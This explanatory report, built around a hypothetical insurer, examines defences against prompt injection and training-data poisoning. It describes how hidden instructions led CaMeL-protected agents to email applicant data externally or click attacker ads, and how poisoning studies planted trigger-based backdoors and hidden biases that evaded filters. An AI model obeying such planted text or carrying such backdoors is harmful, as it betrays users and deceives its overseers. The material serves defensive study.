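If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email other customers' claims to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The planning model has already written the program, which contains no step for sending email.

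*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a guarantee called control-flow integrity, under which an agent can only make tool calls from a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new step.

The guarantee does not ensure that the values are correct, so hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return a total of $9,000 for a $900 repair. An attacker can also exploit branches in the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and hid fake cookie notices in advertisements. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

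The policies in step 5 are meant to limit harm from bad values, but they depend on correct labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labelling is sound, and they found errors in it. In one, CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not if the condition causes the program to leave it alone, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much about the condition. Inserting untrusted text into a longer text could also remove the untrusted label.

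#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. They asked three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into a request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

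The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They compared the set-ups on five language models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with separate channels. The difference between 0.2% and zero is less informative than the applicant example, because the set of attacks was fixed and one model had a rate of zero without any protection. If the insurer's claims model hands its work to a payment agent, it should pass on a claim number and an amount, not a paragraph of text.

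### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests found a higher cost:

| Test | Set-up | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each (Garby and colleagues) | Policies off | 32 or 34 of 48, depending on the model (67% or 71%) |
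| The same banking tasks | Policies on | 18 of 48 with either model (38%) |
| 97 AgentDojo tasks (*SecureClaw* (2026)) | Adapted from the published code | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| 109 screen-based tasks that an unprotected agent had solved (Foerster and colleagues) | Policies off, one attempt | 31 of 109 (28%) |
| The same screen-based tasks | Policies off, best of five attempts | 62 of 109 (57%) |

Two of these sources have rival designs to promote. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, and *SecureClaw* reports that its system completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. Still, the losses are too consistent to dismiss. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL rather than compete with it, tested it on multi-step professional work. They found that, even with policies off, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest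 models, so it may shrink as models improve.

Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for an invoice it has never seen and anticipate every layout. The policies add to the loss by blocking legitimate work. Some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, which means acting on untrusted text. If an attacker replaces the file, the labels stay the same, so CaMeL can't distinguish the fraudulent payment from the honest one.

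In Garby and colleagues' tests, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. In about two thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain, so separating planning from reading was normally enough to stop it. Against these fixed attacks, the policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped less than 1% of attacks. They would probably be more useful against an attacker who targeted the values in the plan, as a fraudulent claimant would.

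The insurer would have to choose its policies carefully. An example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. The amount of a repair claim nearly always comes from an invoice, so this rule would block almost every repair payment. A more practical policy would take the recipient from the insurer's own records and accept invoice amounts below a set limit.

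### A ceiling on the insurer's payments

The insurer can set such a ceiling without adopting CaMeL. If it let the model send any amount to any bank account on its own, from an account holding $5 million, one hidden instruction in an invoice could empty the account.

Now suppose that the model may only submit a claim number and an amount. An ordinary payment program holds the bank credentials and applies four rules:

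- It rejects any amount above $2,000, and a claims handler assesses the claim instead.
- It stops when the day's payments reach $700,000, against about $500,000 on a normal day.
- It pays only accounts that the insurer has already verified, and takes the account number from a register that the model can't edit.
- It makes at most one payment a month to each policyholder's account without extra checks.

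A person may also approve each proposal, but a worst-case calculation should assume that the reviewer misses every bad one. The rules then change the worst loss as follows:

| Limits in force | Worst loss from one hostile claim | Worst loss if an attacker controls all 1,000 proposals in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2,000 ceiling | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Ceiling and daily total | $2,000 | $700,000 |
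| All four rules | $2,000, paid to a known account | $700,000, of which an attacker with ten policyholder accounts receives $20,000 |

The ceiling is the main protection against a single hostile claim. It protects less if the attacker has tampered with the shared price list or the model, because then every proposal can be wrong. Verified accounts then matter more. The insurer could still overpay honest customers by a large sum, but it knows who they are and can ask for the money back. An approved garage would need its own monthly limit, since it may receive many honest payments.

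If 15% of claims are for more than $2,000, handlers have to assess 150 a day without the model's help. Fraudsters also gain a reason to attack the register, for instance by phoning the insurer, posing as a customer and asking to change the account number. Staff should confirm such changes using contact details already on file. The rules don't help an honest claimant if a poisoned document causes the model to recommend refusing a valid claim.

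### Whether access controls prevent breaches

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group (roughly 76 of 78 organisations) lacked proper access controls for AI. In the 2026 edition, the share without proper controls was 92%, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the new sample as 602 organisations, all of which had also suffered breaches.

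Neither percentage shows that access controls prevent breaches. To show that, the researchers would also need to know what share of organisations without an AI breach lacked the controls. If that share were also 97%, the controls would have made no visible difference.

The 2026 edition offers a partial comparison. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that only 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, which leaves 60% that did not. If both figures measured the same thing, an organisation without controls would have been almost eight times as likely to report an AI breach:

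(0.92 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 7.7

This number is not reliable. One question was about having any controls and the other about having proper ones, so an organisation with weak controls could be counted both as having controls and as lacking them. People may also judge their controls improper because they have just had a breach. Organisations that restrict access to AI probably take other precautions too, which could explain the difference. IBM also sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject.

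IBM's cost figures have the same problems. Emerging Europe reports that identity and access management was associated with breach costs $225,622 below average, but adds that the analysis does not show that it caused the difference.

Individual incidents can be better evidence of cause because investigators can trace what the attacker did. In the Amazon Q attack, a properly restricted access token would have blocked the route AWS identified, though the attacker might have found another.

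Experiments provide the strongest evidence, since researchers can change the restriction and keep the tasks and attacks the same. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, adding CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks against one model, GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. The earlier warning about fixed attacks applies here, but there is reason to expect some limits to hold against new attacks, because they don't have to recognise an attack as a filter does. A model with no email tool can't send email however the attacker words the request. This argument depends on how well the software enforces the limit, and it applies better to a missing tool than to CaMeL's complicated labels.

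These experiments measure protection on benchmarks, but restrictions can also disrupt an organisation's daily work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented. The insurer can measure some of this itself by running the payment rules on last month's claims and counting the legitimate payments they would have blocked.

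### Attacks that stay within permitted access

The insurer's permissions do not apply to the public web pages in a model's pretraining data. The insurer can only protect its own copy of the finished model. Checking where the data came from may help if the publisher kept records.

An insider with legitimate access is also hard to stop. One of the few editors of the shared price list could raise the price of a part that an accomplice's garage often replaces. If a second employee has to approve each change, the fraud succeeds only if that employee colludes or is careless. The administrator who assigns permissions is harder to stop, because they can grant access to anyone. The insurer can send a record of every permission change to someone outside the administrator's team, who would at least see the change afterwards.

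The claims model also needs some of the access that a fraudster could exploit. It has to read invoices and propose amounts, so a claimant can submit a $1,900 invoice for a $900 repair without breaking any access rule. Fraudsters who learn about the $2,000 ceiling will probably keep their claims just below it. The insurer can check for this by comparing the number of claims between $1,800 and $2,000 before and after it introduced the ceiling.

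## Checking where data came from and filtering it

Access limits don't stop poison that arrives by a permitted route, such as a fraudulent claim that the insurer once paid or a web page that a dataset's makers chose to include. An organisation can keep records of where its training data came from, so that it notices later changes and can trace bad items to their source. These records cost little and do this narrow job well. The organisation can also filter the data before training to remove poison that was there from the start, though filters catch almost all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others.

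### Seven steps for the insurer's past claims

In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI data security with agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the UK. If the insurer applied that advice to its 50,000 past claims and added a manual check, it would take roughly seven steps:

1. Record where each claim came from, which employee decided it and when it entered the dataset.
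2. Compute a hash of each claim on the day of collection, and store the hashes where nobody who edits claims can change them.
3. Log each later change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it, and keep the earlier version.
4. Run filters that look for duplicates and unusual records.
5. Have someone read a random sample.
6. Recompute the hashes immediately before training. If any claim fails to match, stop the training and audit the database.
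7. Keep a copy of the dataset that passed, labelled with the model version trained on it.

Suppose an employee adds an unusual phrase to 100 settled claims. If the employee edits the files directly, 100 hashes fail to match at step 6, and the insurer can restore the originals. If the employee uses the normal editing screen, the hashes match, and someone has to read the log to notice that one person made 100 signed changes to claims that nobody had a reason to reopen.

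Hashing takes very little computing time, and an ordinary machine can hash 50,000 text records in seconds. Most of the expense comes from storage and extra staff work, since even correcting a misspelt name requires a signed entry. The guidance states a preference for a database that only allows additions, but acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material. An insurer that deletes a former customer's claims should log the deletion too, or the next check will report the missing records as tampering.

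Hashing can only detect changes made after the first hash. If someone altered the claims last year and the insurer hashes them today, the altered versions become the reference copies. The insurer can look for earlier changes by comparing the current records with old backups before hashing them.

### What provenance proves

As with model files, a matching hash and a valid signature prove a record's origin and integrity, but not that it is true or harmless. If a claimant invented a burglary in 2023 and the insurer paid, the record of that claim can pass both checks and still train the model to pay for invented burglaries. The guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed labels that record the origin and edits of a photograph or video. They give context for judging authenticity, but don't show whether the content is true.

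| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches | Nobody has changed the claim since the insurer hashed it | The claim was fraudulent when it arrived |
| A change has a valid signature | Whose key signed the change | The employee was dishonest, or someone stole the key |
| The source log is complete | Which supplier each record came from | The supplier was careless |
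| The supplier certifies its data | The supplier says it knows of no poison | Nobody looked for any |

The last row matters for the open-weight model, because the insurer never sees its pretraining data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to ask a model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer who never searched for poisoned data could honestly sign such a statement. The Centre also suggests asking which filters the developer ran and how well they did in tests, which is more useful. However, it admits that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe a precise method.

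Recording where data came from is useful even when nobody knows at first which records are bad. If the police discover next year that a garage forged its invoices, the insurer can use a source log to find every claim involving that garage, remove those claims and retrain the model. Without the log, the insurer would have to search 50,000 claims for a garage that may appear under several names.

### Web data that changes after someone lists it

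Some public datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from the original websites. The image a user downloads may therefore differ from the one the dataset's makers saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply by buying expired domains and serving new images from the old addresses, while the captions stay the same.

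For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the ten datasets the researchers studied. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. To find out whether people still downloaded the old lists, they bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already poisoned them.

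Dataset makers can keep altered images out by publishing a hash of each image as they first saw it. The user's download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets began publishing hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version did not include hashes.

Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures, and any such change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues found that of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes the check.

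Hashes can't help if the data was already poisoned when someone made the reference copy. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, working through them in a predictable order. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who edits a page shortly before the program copies it can get the edit into the permanent copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. The government guidance repeats that figure as what an attacker could achieve, but the researchers expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below it. They suggested copying pages in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%.

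General web crawls have no trusted original to hash. The guidance suggests relying only on material that appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison them all. Counting websites would not be enough, since the Pravda network runs about 150 of them. The insurer can protect its monthly price list more easily by saving the file that staff approved, recording its hash and training only on that copy, even if the file at the same address later changes.

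### How few poisoned documents an attack needs

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models get larger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

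Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested for this by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and measuring how much more unpredictable the model's output became. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

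The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more to the insurer. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In another test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results:

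attack success rate = (2 ÷ *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. As *b* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The curve implies that *n* has so little influence that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset has 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact curve is less reliable than the general pattern.

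Training settings had a larger effect. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights. If the insurer's claims model behaved like GPT-3.5 Turbo, an employee could probably poison it by altering 100 of the 50,000 past claims.

Souly and colleagues found that a few poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, however much clean data surrounds them. This is hard to reconcile with the government guidance, which recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" it. The guidance says this works if there are few poisoned examples.

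Training on clean data *after* the poisoned data is more promising. When the researchers put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning and followed it with enough clean data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. A backdoor planted during pretraining, which made the model switch to German, also faded with further clean pretraining, though slowly and at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. However, the pretraining backdoors in Zhang's command-running agents survived further training on clean data, so an organisation can't rely on clean training to remove a backdoor.

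The study has other limits. Its main experiments tested only gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a fraudster, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. The largest model tested, with 13 billion weights, is small compared with the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for those. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

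### Reading a random sample

If an attack needs only a few hundred documents, someone checking the data by hand may never see one. When a share *p* of the records is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one is:

chance of including poison = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record, the sample size *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of records that are poisoned. If 250 of the insurer's 50,000 claims are poisoned, *p* is 0.5% and the sample needs about 600 claims. The 13-billion-weight model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on 260 billion word fragments, or 260 million documents if each document has 1,000 fragments.

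| Dataset | Poisoned items | Items to read for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 past claims | 250 | About 600 |
| 50,000 past claims | 100 | About 1,500 |
| 50,000 past claims | 50 | About 3,000 |
| 260 million documents | 250 | About 3.1 million |

One person could read 600 claims in 20 hours at two minutes each, but would need about 29 years of full-time work to read 3.1 million documents at one minute each. Hand sampling is therefore practical for the insurer's fine-tuning data but close to useless for finding a few hundred documents in a pretraining set.

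All of these figures assume that the reader recognises every poisoned claim they see. If a reader spots only half of them, the first sample has to double to about 1,200. A poisoned claim may also be impossible to recognise on its own. A claim that contains the phrase "as per my late uncle's wishes" and ends in full payment looks unremarkable until someone notices the same phrase in 99 others. Readers' attention also flags, which further lowers the chance of detection.

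Finding a poisoned claim in a sample doesn't remove the others. A sample of 600 claims would contain, on average, three of the 250 poisoned ones, and staff would then have to work out what those three had in common and search the other claims for it.

The change log is a better guide to which claims to read. Suppose it shows that staff changed 400 of the 50,000 claims after settlement. A random sample of 600 would include about five of those. Reading all 400 takes less time and covers every claim changed after settlement. It would miss fraudulent claims that were already poisoned when they arrived, so the insurer still needs to read a random sample of the others.

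### What automatic filters catch

A filter can read every record, which a person can't. Some filters count words and flag records with unusual ones. Others ask a language model to judge whether a record looks suspicious, or turn each record into a list of numbers and look for outliers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first tried two of these methods on known kinds of poison:

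| Poisoned data | Caught by the word-count filter | Caught by the language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with an invented trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes that change a model's wider behaviour | 0% | 100% |
| Answers that carry a hidden code | Not reported | 100% |

These results are excellent, but the filters had help in every case except the trigger word. The researchers tuned the filters to the attack for the Hitler and dishes data, and gave the judge the codebook for the coded answers. A real defender seldom knows that much. Without such help, the judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 3,900 honest claims among the insurer's 50,000.

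The insurer could train the model without the flagged claims, which would take much less work than reading them. But filters tend to flag anything unusual, including honest claims such as one for flood damage to a vintage car. If the insurer dropped all such claims, the model would learn less about the cases in which it most needs examples.

### Phantom Transfer

The same filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack, which they published in February 2026. The attack gives a model a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion by training it on examples that appear only to teach it to answer briefly. No example mentions the target. The researchers tested four targets on four models, using a standard set of 52,000 instructions, and the bias transferred in nearly every combination of target and model.

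The researchers then tried 11 defences that work on the training data, and none stopped the attack consistently. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Others gave the defender more knowledge than any real defender would have. In one, the researchers gave a judge model the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. In another, they trained a classifier on samples of the poison. They also had a different model rewrite every answer in the dataset.

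To measure the result, they asked each trained model to name its favourite leader, country or religion in 50 different wordings. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The table gives the share of answers that named it after GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, had trained on the defended data:

| Target | Random removal of 10% | Judge that knew the attack | Classifier trained on the poison | Every answer rewritten |
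|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| The United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

The paper describes the effect of the judge and of rewriting as marginal, which understates some of the results. Rewriting cut the Reagan result by more than two thirds, and the classifier eliminated the Stalin result. But a defender can't know in advance which attack a defence will stop, and rewriting did nothing against the pro-British data. The classifier also wasn't very accurate. It had to sort examples into five groups and got about 30% right, when guessing would give 20%.

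The word-count and judge filters failed because the poisoned examples contained almost nothing they could detect. The filters flagged at most 6% of these examples, about the same share as for clean examples in other tests. The researchers suspect that models learn many weak associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, and that the poison works through these. They have not identified the patterns responsible. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

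By default, every example in the training data was poisoned. In a separate test with smaller datasets, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments it depended on their number. The attack worked best on open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, and much less well on questions with few reasonable answers. A claims model that mostly outputs an amount and a short reason may therefore be harder to attack this way, although nobody has tested this.

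### Small numbers and large shares

The two studies suggest that dataset size and filtering protect against different attackers. A stranger who slips 250 documents into a huge dataset can plant a backdoor despite the clean text around them. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, but a filter would have a good chance of catching their documents, which contained a repeated trigger and a page of gibberish. Phantom Transfer gets past the filters, but the attacker has to supply a large part of the dataset, which usually means being the supplier or breaking into the supplier's systems.

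The insurer's past claims come from thousands of claimants and many handlers, so no outsider controls a large share of them. If the insurer instead paid a firm to write 50,000 example decisions, or had another company's model generate them, a single source would control the whole dataset. The insurer couldn't rely on a filter or a careful reader to notice a hidden bias. For bought or generated data, the choice of supplier matters more than the quality of the filter. The insurer can also limit how much of the dataset comes from any one supplier. The right limit is unclear, because the attack still worked when only 40% of the data was poisoned.

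An attack that needed only a few examples and left nothing recognisable in them would defeat both protections. Neither paper demonstrates such an attack, but neither gives a reason to think it impossible. The insurer should therefore also test the model after training, for example by comparing its answers with those of the original download. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find biased content that appears only in the fine-tuned model.

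### Filtering out a known subject

Filtering works much better when the defender knows what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce open-weight models with little knowledge of biological threats, using harmless but related biology as a stand-in. Their filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list and cleared the rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents, using very little computing power. A small language model then checked the flagged documents to identify which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

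One study compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the unwanted subject and about as well on everything else. They also resisted attempts to reteach it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood.

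The researchers were removing unwanted knowledge, which differs in two important ways from removing poison that an attacker planted. They could build their list of terms from more than 24,000 example documents, while someone looking for a backdoor doesn't know its subject. They could also accept removing too much, and their stricter filter, which skipped the second stage, discarded about one document in 12.

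A filter can probably keep a model from learning a broad subject even if it misses a few documents, but a few hundred missed documents may be enough to create a backdoor. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 2,500. At 99%, the attacker has to publish 25,000. Someone editing Wikipedia by hand would struggle to publish that many, but someone who runs a network of websites could do it with generated text.

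Even perfect filtering of the training data does not stop a model from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on the forbidden subject well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Clean training data therefore does not protect the insurer's model from a false price list in its document store. Filtering also seems to work less well on general tendencies than on facts. The researchers cite other studies in which removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack.

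### Checking answers against known facts

When attackers poison training data with false statements, a defender can check the model's answers instead of the data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, describes such a check. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models became more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

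The researchers then compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × share caught × share correct ÷ (share caught + share correct)

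By this calculation, about 80% of the alarms were correct and roughly one in five was false. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

The insurer can do something similar with much simpler data. A program can compare each proposed payment with the price list and the policy limit, and hold back a proposal to pay $9,000 for a $900 bumper, whether the error came from a poisoned claim, a tampered model or an instruction hidden in the invoice. The program can't check whether the accident happened. It is also only as reliable as the price list, which therefore needs the same hashes and change log as the training data.

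## Having people review data, outputs and actions

When an insurance claim is processed, a program can compare the proposed payment with a price list, but a person is more likely to notice that the dent in the photograph doesn't match the accident the claimant described. Many organisations therefore also rely on human review. In experiments, reviewers catch some mistakes but accept many bad suggestions, and they tend to check less carefully when they have too much to review.

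### What each reviewer needs

The insurer could have people review the past claims before it trains the model on them, the model's proposed payouts before it pays them, and the actions that developers' coding assistants propose.

| Job | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data | The claim, the decision, any later changes and similar claims | What the right decision would have been | The use of that record, or the whole training run |
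| Checking outputs | The proposed payment, invoice, photographs and policy wording | How to assess a claim without the model | The payment, before any money leaves |
| Approving actions | The exact command, and the files or people it affects | What the user asked for, and whether anyone can undo the action | The action, and the rest of the agent's task |

Reviewers need to be able to stop an action before it takes effect. If the payment software sends the day's payments at noon whether or not a handler has reviewed them, the handler can only report a fraud afterwards. The software should hold each payment or command until someone responds, and treat no response as a refusal.

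Reviewers also have different amounts of time. Someone reading a random sample of past claims can take weeks, while a developer who gets a permission request in the middle of a task usually wants to carry on. Most experiments have tested how well people review outputs and actions, and little is known about how well they spot poisoned training data.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. Commission errors involve following bad advice against the evidence, as when a claims handler accepts a model's suggestion to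 approve $9,000 for a bumper with the $900 invoice on the screen. If the handler fails to question a forged invoice because the model raised no warning, that is an omission error.

Limited attention explains much of this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify.

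*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

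Bad items are usually much rarer than 12 in 40. If one of the insurer's 1,000 daily payments is bad, a handler who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and may never hear about the mistake. The handler gets almost no practice at spotting bad payments and has little reason to expect one, so their attention is likely to drift.

### Doctors who got wrong advice from language models

Many of the experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the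 six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

The doctors given the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, first-choice accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower, twice the overall gap.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that is closer to the insurer's situation because it had doctors correct drafts. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

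Showing a model's sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and citations. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

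The danger lay in cases where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

The insurer can't assume these rates would apply to its own reviewers. The doctors in Biro's study and the misled doctors in Pakistan saw suggestions that were wrong 22% to 50% of the time, and people who see one bad payment in 1,000 may do worse. But none of these doctors was treating a real patient, and they might have taken more care if they had been.

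Two other trials look more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its suggestion in 12 of those 120 (10%), or 0.2% of all readings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no systematic difference. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

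### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = difference between the two average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

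People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both effects. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

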